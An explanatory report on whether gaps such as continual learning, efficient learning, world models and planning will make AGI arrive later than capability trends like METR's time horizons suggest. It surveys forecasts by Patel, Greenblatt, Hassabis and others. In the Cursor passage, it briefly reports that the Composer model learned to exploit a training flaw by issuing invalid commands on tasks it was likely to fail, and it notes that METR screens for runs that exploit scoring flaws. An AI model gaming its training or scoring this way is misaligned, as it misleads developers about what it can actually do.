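# Do missing capabilities such as continual learning mean AGI will take longer than trends suggest?

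## Why would a lack of continual learning delay AGI, and can current methods make up for it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forecasters often predict when it will arrive by measuring how fast AI systems have improved and extrapolating from that rate. Some observers think this gives dates that are too early, because today's systems lack an ability that the measurements don't capture. They often point to continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, the way an employee gets better at a job over the first months.

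The AI systems in this debate are mostly large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. They then usually add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use. The user's messages, along with any files or search results, go into the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. The model can learn from this text within a session, for instance by picking up a writing style from a few samples. This in-context learning does not change the weights, so the improvement is lost when the session ends.

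Suppose the longest task that AI can complete takes a person one working day, and that this length doubles every six months. A month-long task, about 20 working days, is 4.3 doublings away, so a forecaster who extrapolates the trend would expect AI to complete one in 26 months. This forecast is reliable only if the skills a month-long task requires are among those that have been improving.

### What the delay argument needs

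A lack of continual learning would delay AGI past the date a trend implies only if AGI requires continual learning, the trend can keep rising without it, and the ability arrives after that date. For example, if the trend implies AGI in 2028 but human-like continual learning arrives in 2032, the delay is four years. If the ability arrives in 2027, there is no delay, even if AGI requires it.

This is why people who agree that models cannot learn on the job can still disagree by years about when AGI will arrive. Some expect long context windows and good notes to substitute for this kind of learning. Others expect the shortfall to shrink as models improve in general, or expect researchers to fix it in time.

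### Patel's case, and how it changed

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, made a popular version of the argument in June 2025. Patel (2025) had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to help produce his show by cleaning up automatic transcripts, picking clips to post, and co-writing essays. These short, text-only tasks suit LLMs about as well as any office work does, but he rated the results five out of ten. It bothered him more that the models did not get better with practice. His human editors had improved by noticing small things about what his audience liked. He could rewrite a model's instructions, but this helped little.

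He did see the model learn within a single session. When he co-wrote an essay with it, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs would be bad, and he would rewrite them himself. After that, it would start making good suggestions, but it lost this improvement by the next session.

Patel's analogy is a saxophone lesson in which every student gets one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes notes for the next one, who is also a beginner. However good the notes become, no student plays well. The analogy relies on a motor skill, which is hard to convey in text, but much office work is already text. Patel acknowledged this for software engineering. The two sides disagree about how much other white-collar work resembles learning the saxophone.

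He concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had told him to expect automation of white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled. Progress did not stop, so nobody can test his estimate, and his dated forecasts are more useful. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from end to end as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including emailing people for missing invoices. He gave 2032 as his date for AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. His example was an AI video editor that after six months understands his channel and his preferences as well as a person would. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he expected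 such learning by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up research.

Both of Patel's bets are still unresolved, and he stressed that his uncertainty was wide. The computing power used for frontier training runs had been growing more than fourfold a year, which cannot continue past about 2030. He expected the yearly chance of AGI to drop sharply after that, so if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it could take much longer.

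Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying for thousands of RL environments, where models practice specific skills such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He found this hard to reconcile with short timelines, because building in skills beforehand is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and AGI is not close if they won't. He gave the example of a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel's answer was that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each lab's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task.

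The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggested, because a company that expected a human-like learner in three years would still buy environments that earn back their cost in one year. It is evidence against such a learner arriving within months. Patel predicted that in 2026 some company would release something it called continual learning, but that the human-level version might take another five to ten years.

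In August 2026, Patel still wrote in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AIs could not do whole jobs as well as people while they had to pass notes from one session to the next. He shortened his forecast that November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He now expects AIs to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027, whereas earlier in the year he would have said this would take most of a decade. He changed his forecast because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics, and because he thinks AI research, like mathematics, offers plenty of results that a machine can check.

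Eleven days later Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, repeated that the missing learning abilities hold models back. He remarked that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". He still thought the ability to learn on the job mattered, but he no longer expected it to come late, because automated AI researchers, though narrow, would develop the general ability. In December 2025 he had called that same idea super implausible, because such researchers would lack the learning abilities of a child while looking for an algorithm that people had sought for most of a century.

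### Greenblatt's reply: a gap of degree

In a June 2025 comment on Patel's first essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had already guessed that AI would fully automate AI research before it matched the best humans at learning on the job. He agreed with much of the essay, including a median estimate of about 2032 for drastic change, but rejected the claim that RL differs in kind from human learning.

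In his account, people on the job learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Sometimes a colleague tells them, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. Reinforcement learning (RL) can work the same way, but current models are worse than people at two parts of it. The first is judging their own work correctly, and continuing to do so when training optimizes against those judgments. The second is sample efficiency, or how much they improve from each example or attempt. Models have each ability to some degree, and they were getting better at both.

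A difference of degree can still last for years if it is large enough. In June 2026 Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, estimated that models in training are a millionth as sample-efficient as humans. Self-checking was also still a problem. When Patel (2026) asked in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* what might keep superintelligence from arriving by 2036, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said among other things that models "can't check themselves well enough".

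Greenblatt also argued that AI systems usually fail for other reasons before a lack of on-the-job learning limits them. In mid-2025, AI systems working alone on software could not match a person given three hours, which he attributed to their being poor agents or confused. He thought that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) plus a little RL would probably have worked even for the podcast chores, but no company had made this easy to use.

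He also calculated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while training runs would soon use 10²⁷, some three thousand times as many. A model that learned as much per operation as a top human would therefore be vastly superhuman almost at once. On this view, AGI does not require human-level sample efficiency, because a system could make up for worse learning with far more practice. This is harder for work that offers little practice. As Patel pointed out in June 2026, a developer can set a thousand copies of a model on the same software task, but nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand times.

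### What the substitutes keep and what they lose

**Long context.** The simplest substitute for continual learning is to keep the same session going. Everything in the session stays available word for word, and the model learns from it with something like human efficiency. According to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a context window of 128,000 tokens (word fragments) holds about a 300-page book, and windows of a million tokens or more are starting to appear. If a new employee needs six months of experience to become useful, a context window may one day hold that much.

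Memory limits how much a model can keep in context. Patel uses the example of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Its working record of the context grows by 320 kilobytes with every token, so a million-token context takes up about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of the weights themselves. Patel estimates that a million tokens covers roughly one hour of video, which is not much for a video editor. Training, by contrast, left only about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token of training text, a 35-million-fold difference. Other designs compress the record, but Patel doubts that architecture is the real bottleneck. He worries more that a model which keeps everything never has to reduce its experience to the few lessons that matter, and that whatever it learns stays outside the weights.

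**Summaries and note files.** When a session outgrows the model's context window, coding tools compress it into a summary. Other systems keep files of instructions and preferences that the model reads at the start of each session, or search a database for relevant passages. These methods preserve facts and decisions well but often lose the reasons behind them. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would undo an optimization he and the tool had worked out together, because the summary had left out why they made it. Models can also use notes at the wrong time. *When Memories Get Good* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a stored note when it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored it. It expects such memory to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

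Patel's own team provides a small sign of this. A sponsor message on the September podcast describes the team using an AI product, Grok Bot, to match his notes to moments in a transcript, suggest edits based on a file of his preferences, and send him candidate clips to review. These tasks are close to the ones on which he had rated AI five out of ten. The evidence is limited because the message is a paid advertisement and Patel still employs editors.

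A developer can instead collect experience and **repeatedly fine-tune** the model on it. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. Every weight helps store many things, so a change that fits new material disturbs what the network learned before. Researchers saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as no less of a problem in modern LLMs. Mixing old data into the new helps. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged, also helps, but it suits small adjustments better than new skills.

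The software company Cursor repeatedly updates its commercial coding model, Composer, using customers' interactions with it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so training came to favor invalid commands on tasks where the model was likely to fail.

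This way of learning from deployment works, but it gives every customer the same model. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organizations. The method also needs a huge volume of similar feedback, whereas Patel's editor has to learn from one person's few remarks a day.

In June, Patel was hopeful about on-policy self-distillation, a technique that needs less data. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its context acts as the teacher. The same model without that context is the student, and training moves its predictions closer to the teacher's, token by token. Nobody has to supply a reward, and he expected the changes to be small enough to preserve older knowledge. But according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, said on the September podcast that both ordinary fine-tuning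 and on-policy distillation lead to catastrophic forgetting after some hundreds of small updates. RL updates preserve more knowledge because they change the model so little, but for the same reason they add little.

Personal weights are also expensive to run. Chips run a set of weights efficiently only when they process many requests at once. Patel estimated in August that DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400. A private copy serving one person might use computing power a hundred times less efficiently, though a large company could have enough simultaneous requests to run its own copy efficiently.

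**Updating weights during use.** The most ambitious designs update some of the model's weights while it reads. Titans, from Google Research, adds a small memory network alongside the main model that adjusts its weights when the input is surprising. Its successor, Hope, has blocks that update at different speeds, so the fast ones can take in new material while the slow ones retain older material.

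To test forgetting, researchers took an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, replaced the parts that normally stay fixed with blocks of this kind, and trained it on a further 15 billion tokens. The model then learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it forgot the first language when it learned the second. With three levels of memory, it came close to the score it had reached when it learned only one language.

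That is a real gain on the exact problem, but the largest Hope model built from scratch had only 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier system. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He said a human-level learner would also have to gather its own training data and work out what problem it was solving. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, sees less of a barrier and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

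### Anthropic's optimism, checked in December 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning is an easier problem than it looks. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way".

With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong if "satisfying" means learning as an employee does. In July, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observed in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. In August, Patel wrote about what would happen once continual learning works. In September, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, wrote that if there is no superintelligence by 2036, which he thought unlikely, his default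 explanation would include a failure to solve continual learning. But Douglas didn't specify a test for his prediction, and someone who counts better notes and longer sessions could judge it more favorably.

Amodei's looser claim has held up better, though the evidence is indirect. By Anthropic's own figures, which Patel cites, Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That is still well short of doing the whole job, but the work takes place inside one organization with its own tools and habits, where a lack of continual learning was expected to hold AI back. If Claude did this with fixed weights, as Patel's August description of the industry implies, then long sessions and notes are already more useful in AI research than his experience with transcripts suggested.

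## Which other capabilities do critics call missing, and how have their claims fared?

Besides continual learning, critics say LLMs lack capabilities including efficient learning, an understanding of the physical world, and planning. Some claim that LLMs cannot do a particular task at all, which one clear success refutes. Others claim that LLMs can learn the task but need far more data, practice or computing power than a person does. Success alone is little evidence against this second claim, because testing it also requires measuring how much of these resources the LLM used.

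The difference affects how long AGI will take. If LLMs cannot do something that AGI requires, developers will have to build another kind of system first, but if LLMs only learn it inefficiently, developers can often make up for that with more practice, as Greenblatt argued.

### Efficient learning and abstraction

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. On this definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data.

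Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to fit the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with the color of its outline. The solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule and relies only on basic ideas such as objects and counting, so memorized facts help little. People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle in the first set, ARC-AGI-1, and about five minutes for one in ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle combines several rules.

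ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to learn the controls and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games.

The scores below come mainly from ARC Prize's *Results* and the foundation's other reports.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | May 2025 | 3% | – | – |
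| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | – | – |
| Frontier models | March 2026 | – | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The early ARC-AGI-3 scores exaggerate the gap somewhat. As eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains, the score falls with the square of the extra actions, so an AI that takes 100 steps where a person takes 10 gets 1%. A model could therefore finish levels but score close to zero because it used too many actions. But six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra on the adapted setup used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead of AI in action efficiency.

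In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses the record when it gets long. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore partly measures how much a model loses when it can rely only on its notes, the same limitation Patel complained about in office work.

Chollet argued in the spring that when people build elaborate scaffolding around a model, the intelligence is in the scaffolding. That objection is weaker here, because OpenAI's context tools are not specific to these games, and human players don't forget their reasoning after every move either. Still, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with notes alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fairest comparison with earlier models is 62.7% against 7.8%.

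These results refute the claim that LLM-based systems cannot work out unfamiliar rules from a few observations. As recently as January, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had concluded that frontier models could still reason only in areas their training knowledge covered. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a model that learns new games in fewer moves than people do.

These results do not show that the models learn everything this well. A private test set stops a company from training on the answers, but not from training on thousands of similar puzzles, and The Decoder has described labs tuning their systems to ARC's logic. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't require a general system. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's contest winner scored 91.25% on the private puzzles with a program that runs offline, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. Skill at the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles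 also carries over poorly to the ARC-AGI-3 games. In November, the small model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games.

The comparison with people is also imperfect. The foundation paid participants for attending and for each game they completed, so they had little reason to limit their moves. More importantly, the action count covers only experience within the game and leaves out everything Astra absorbed in training. Joscha Bach's objection concerns that training. Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn better.

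ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress toward generalization but does not call it AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals. The organization is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that correct answers show real abstraction. In her view, people understand new situations by analogy with familiar ones, and a system that has grasped a concept should recognize it in any form. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis tested this with letter puzzles such as "If 'abcd' changes to 'abce', what should 'ijkl' change to?" When they shuffled the alphabet and showed the new order, people did about as well as before, while GPT models did much worse. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the models failed because they had trouble counting positions in the shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 could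 solve the shuffled puzzles when it could write and run code.

Mitchell and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with simple ARC-style puzzles, this time asking for the rule as well as the answer. OpenAI's o3 gave about as many correct answers as people when it received the grids as text, but part of its score came from shortcuts. Its stated rules relied more often than people's on superficial features, such as the numbers that stood for the colors, and its accuracy fell sharply when it received images. Astra's notes on the games record which objects exist, how they interact and which moves should follow. That is some evidence that newer models rely less on shortcuts, but nobody has yet shown that such rules still work as well as a person's when the same problem is presented in a different form.

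### World models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in late 2025, argues that a system trained on text learns how people describe the world but not how it behaves. His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative.

Yann LeCun said in an April 2026 talk that almost no AI agents could predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He wants them to have a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. An agent could then try out several plans in the model and carry out the one with the best predicted result.

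Such a model has to learn from video and other sensor data, which are harder to predict than text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail, such as the exact movement of leaves, is unpredictable and doesn't matter. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, therefore turns each scene into an abstract description and predicts the next description instead of the pixels. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that new preprints from his circle supported predicting these descriptions, but that the current models were still brittle.

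One reply is that predicting text already requires a good deal of knowledge about the world. To continue a story in which someone drops a glass on a stone floor, for example, a model has to represent in some form what happens to glass. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes this argument to Musser and adds that LLMs can call on other programs for tasks they do poorly.

The ARC-AGI-3 games give better evidence than either argument. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra could run code, and it wrote separate programs to navigate, handle combat and model the guards' patrols. It then wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. These programs closely match LeCun's definition of a world model, and Astra used them for planning, as he recommends. His April remark was reasonable when frontier models scored under 1% on these games, but by September it was out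 of date for simple, rule-bound worlds.

None of the ARC results contradict LeCun's argument about the physical world. In July, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he granted that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless" for video and industrial sensor data. He pointed to the absence of household robots and fully self-driving cars. He was still defending JEPA in September at the European Conference on Computer Vision, where Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026) summarizes him as arguing that language alone will never get AI across the threshold of the physical world. But if AGI means nearly all the *intellectual* work people do, a machine could reach it without being able to clear a table, so this limitation would not delay it. In April, LeCun said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were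 on a good path to human-level intelligence.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agrees that AGI needs world models but rejects the conclusion about LLMs. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he says that large foundation models will certainly be a key component of AGI, but that it's an open question whether they will be the only one. He sees the beginnings of a world model in DeepMind's video generator, Veo, which has learned some intuitive physics from video.

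In January 2026 he thought AGI probably needed one or two more breakthroughs, and he named continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context and long-term planning as gaps. Fortune (2026) also lists learning from a few examples. According to Mathrubhumi, he complained in February that models were inconsistent, because they could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still get elementary mathematics wrong. In April he named much the same gaps.

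Hassabis's forecast changed much faster than his list of missing capabilities. In January he put AGI five to ten years away. In May he said 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he said two to three years, or 2028 to 2029. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) attributes the change partly to progress in autonomous agents. He may also have adopted an easier definition of AGI. In January he included physical skills of the kind athletes have, but Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gives his October definition as the full range of human cognitive abilities. His example shows that a person can believe several capabilities are missing and still expect AGI within three years.

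One of his demands, that a system invent theories as well as prove things, remains untested. He proposes training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity. AI's recent successes in mathematics do not meet that standard, because AI has mostly settled questions that people had already posed.

### Experience and generalization

Over about two months in the fall of 2025, three well-known researchers said on Patel's podcast that LLMs were further from human ability than the industry believed.

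Richard Sutton called LLMs a dead end. He argued that they imitate what people have written, whereas an animal has goals, acts, and learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened. By 2026 he had co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way. He told Sequoia Capital that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, a milder verdict than "dead end". His main argument now is the "big world hypothesis", which says that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and has to be updated continuously. He considers training on synthetic data a big mistake for the same reason.

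Oak Lab wants to build a mind with a trillion adjustable numbers that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. The lab builds on continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps resetting a small share of a network's least useful units. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed that this lets networks keep learning new tasks long after ordinary networks lose the ability. Losing the ability to learn new tasks is a different problem from forgetting old ones, so the paper does not by itself support Sutton's confidence that forgetting is curable. The networks were also tiny compared with the one he is aiming for.

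The usual reply to Sutton is that RL already gives LLMs goals and lets them learn from their own attempts. Astra also does much of what he asks for when it plays an unfamiliar game. It acts, observes and corrects its expectations, but only within a session. His remaining objection is therefore mostly that LLMs lack continual learning.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes the best, and another who practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He said the second student would have the better career, but that companies train their models like the first. This would explain how a model can do brilliantly on tests and then, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one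 and later bring back the first. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

Sutskever's claim is harder to test than Sutton's. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against it if generalizing means coping with a new game after a few dozen moves, but they are barely relevant if generalizing means becoming broadly competent with little *training*, because Astra had far more than 10,000 hours of training. Needing little training matters less for AGI if a company can train a model once on a huge range of tasks and rely on learning within a session for the rest. How well that works depends on how much real work resembles the training.

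Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who once led AI at Tesla, rejected the phrase "year of agents" and expected a decade of agents instead. His milestone was an agent that a company could employ like an intern. He listed continual learning, the ability to use images and computers, and general intelligence among the things agents lacked. He also drew on his experience with self-driving cars, where each step in reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before.

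Karpathy's own coding changed within months of his forecast. In January 2026 he wrote that between November and December he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself, with autocomplete, to leaving about 80% to agents. That doesn't refute his forecast of a decade, since he still watched the agents closely and an intern does more than write code. But the most valuable use of agents arrived near the start of that period, so it would have been a bad mistake to read his forecast as ten years of little change.

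### Planning and the "wall"

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, concluded that LLMs cannot plan and should propose ideas for a separate program to check. His group's PlanBench provides the clearest before-and-after test of such a claim. It includes Blocksworld problems, which require rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. A disguised version keeps the logic but replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones, so that a model can't rely on examples it has read. In a September 2024 paper, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported that the best ordinary LLM solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and that no ordinary LLM reached 5% on the disguised ones.

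The same paper tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only 23.6% of longer problems, which needed at least 20 steps. A conventional planning program solved every plain problem in a fraction of a second. By late 2025 the gap between language models and such programs had narrowed. Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many problems from a recent planning competition as LAMA, a strong conventional planner, though GPT-5, like o1-preview, solved fewer when they disguised the words.

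The claim that models cannot plan held for one generation of models but not for the next. Kambhampati has since argued that reasoning models succeed because their training builds in the checking he recommended, and that the text they produce before answering should not be taken as a record of human-like thought. He may well be right about how these models work, but that is no reason to expect planning to hold back AGI. The tests do not settle questions about cost or about reliability on long plans.

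The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the broadest claim, writing in a March 2022 essay that deep learning was hitting a wall and that more data and computing power would not fix its unreliability. He recommended combining neural networks with symbols, such as the explicit rules and variables used in algebra and ordinary programs.

In November 2024, news reports seemed to prove him right. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had leveled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its gains were modest for its size.

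But the reports concerned only pretraining. Companies were already turning to RL and to having models reason longer when used, and the jump in planning scores had come two months before the reports. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 95.8% afterward. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 98% for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. Hassabis says his company never saw the slowdown and still finds room to improve pretraining.

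This episode is a warning to both sides. Extrapolating from pretraining alone would have led people to expect too much of it, but those who took its slowdown for the end of progress did not foresee the largest gains so far. A trend in AI capabilities may continue through a change of method, but only if researchers have the next method ready in time, as they did in 2024.

Marcus (2026) responded to Astra in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on the day ARC Prize published its analysis. He accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance and took its symbolic notes as vindication, since he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He may deserve some credit, but OpenAI has disclosed too little to show whether Astra contains the kind of hybrid he had in mind or is an LLM that simply learned to write in symbols. The distinction makes little difference to the date of AGI, because the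 trend measures whole systems. Marcus still doubts Astra's robustness. He denies that it is AGI, and expects it to do best where a machine can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

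## What do the trends measure, and do they carry over to real work?

Marcus's doubt about open-ended tasks also applies to the trend lines. Forecasters most often extrapolate the one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the models, and times them. Each task usually gets about four human attempts. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt skews less than it would an ordinary average. Each model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,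 reviewers also look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

METR then fits a curve for each model that relates success to length:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. β sets how quickly success falls each time t doubles, and for a given β, a more capable model has a higher α. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side of the equation is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, α = 6 and β = 1, the 50% horizon is 64 minutes. The 80% horizon on the same curve is about 24 minutes, because the model succeeds four times out of five only on shorter tasks.

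A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish much faster when they succeed. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore not have turned many of its failures into successes.

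Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper, which found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, METR's data showed that the doubling time had shortened to about four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

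A work year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times as long as a 40-hour work week, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes 5.6 doublings. At the recent rate, models would complete year-long tasks in about 20 months, or around the middle of 2028. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take about 40 months, until early 2030. The rate matters much more than the starting point. If the true horizon today were 20 hours instead of 40, each date would be only one doubling time later.

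### What the number leaves out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that they are fair to models and people who have never seen the project. But most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and warns that someone who knows the project would probably be faster.

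Patel complained that his editors improved over months and the models didn't. METR's measurements mostly exclude the advantage of months of learning, because the people it times are also in their first hours on the job. A model can score well on such tasks without remembering anything from last month, so a rising time horizon is weak evidence that a lack of continual learning doesn't matter.

But the omission should shrink as tasks get longer. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried. A person who spends 40 hours on such a task learns a good deal, and a person who spends 2,000 hours on one is no longer a new hire. To complete year-long tasks, a model would need continual learning or a very good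 substitute. If neither arrives, the trend should slow when task lengths reach somewhere between a week and a year, though it had not slowed by November.

The tasks are also mostly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A critic writing in Transformer replied that these other trends have the same flaws as the first, since annotators often guessed how long the tasks take humans and AI companies tune their models for the tests.

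For some work, how long a task takes a human may be the wrong measure of how hard it is for a model. METR found that it predicted success poorly on video-understanding tasks. In an April 2026 study of thousands of workers' evaluations, Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of jobs. Where this is true, a model's record on one-hour tasks is weak evidence of how it will do on ten-hour ones, and a forecast that extends the time horizon to such jobs has little basis.

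### How reliable the measurements are

The longest tasks matter most for forecasts, and METR has had few of them. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the suite METR released in January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. In late 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with the January suite.

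Small choices in the analysis also matter more once models solve most of the tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modeling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The November update adds much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would take to complete them.

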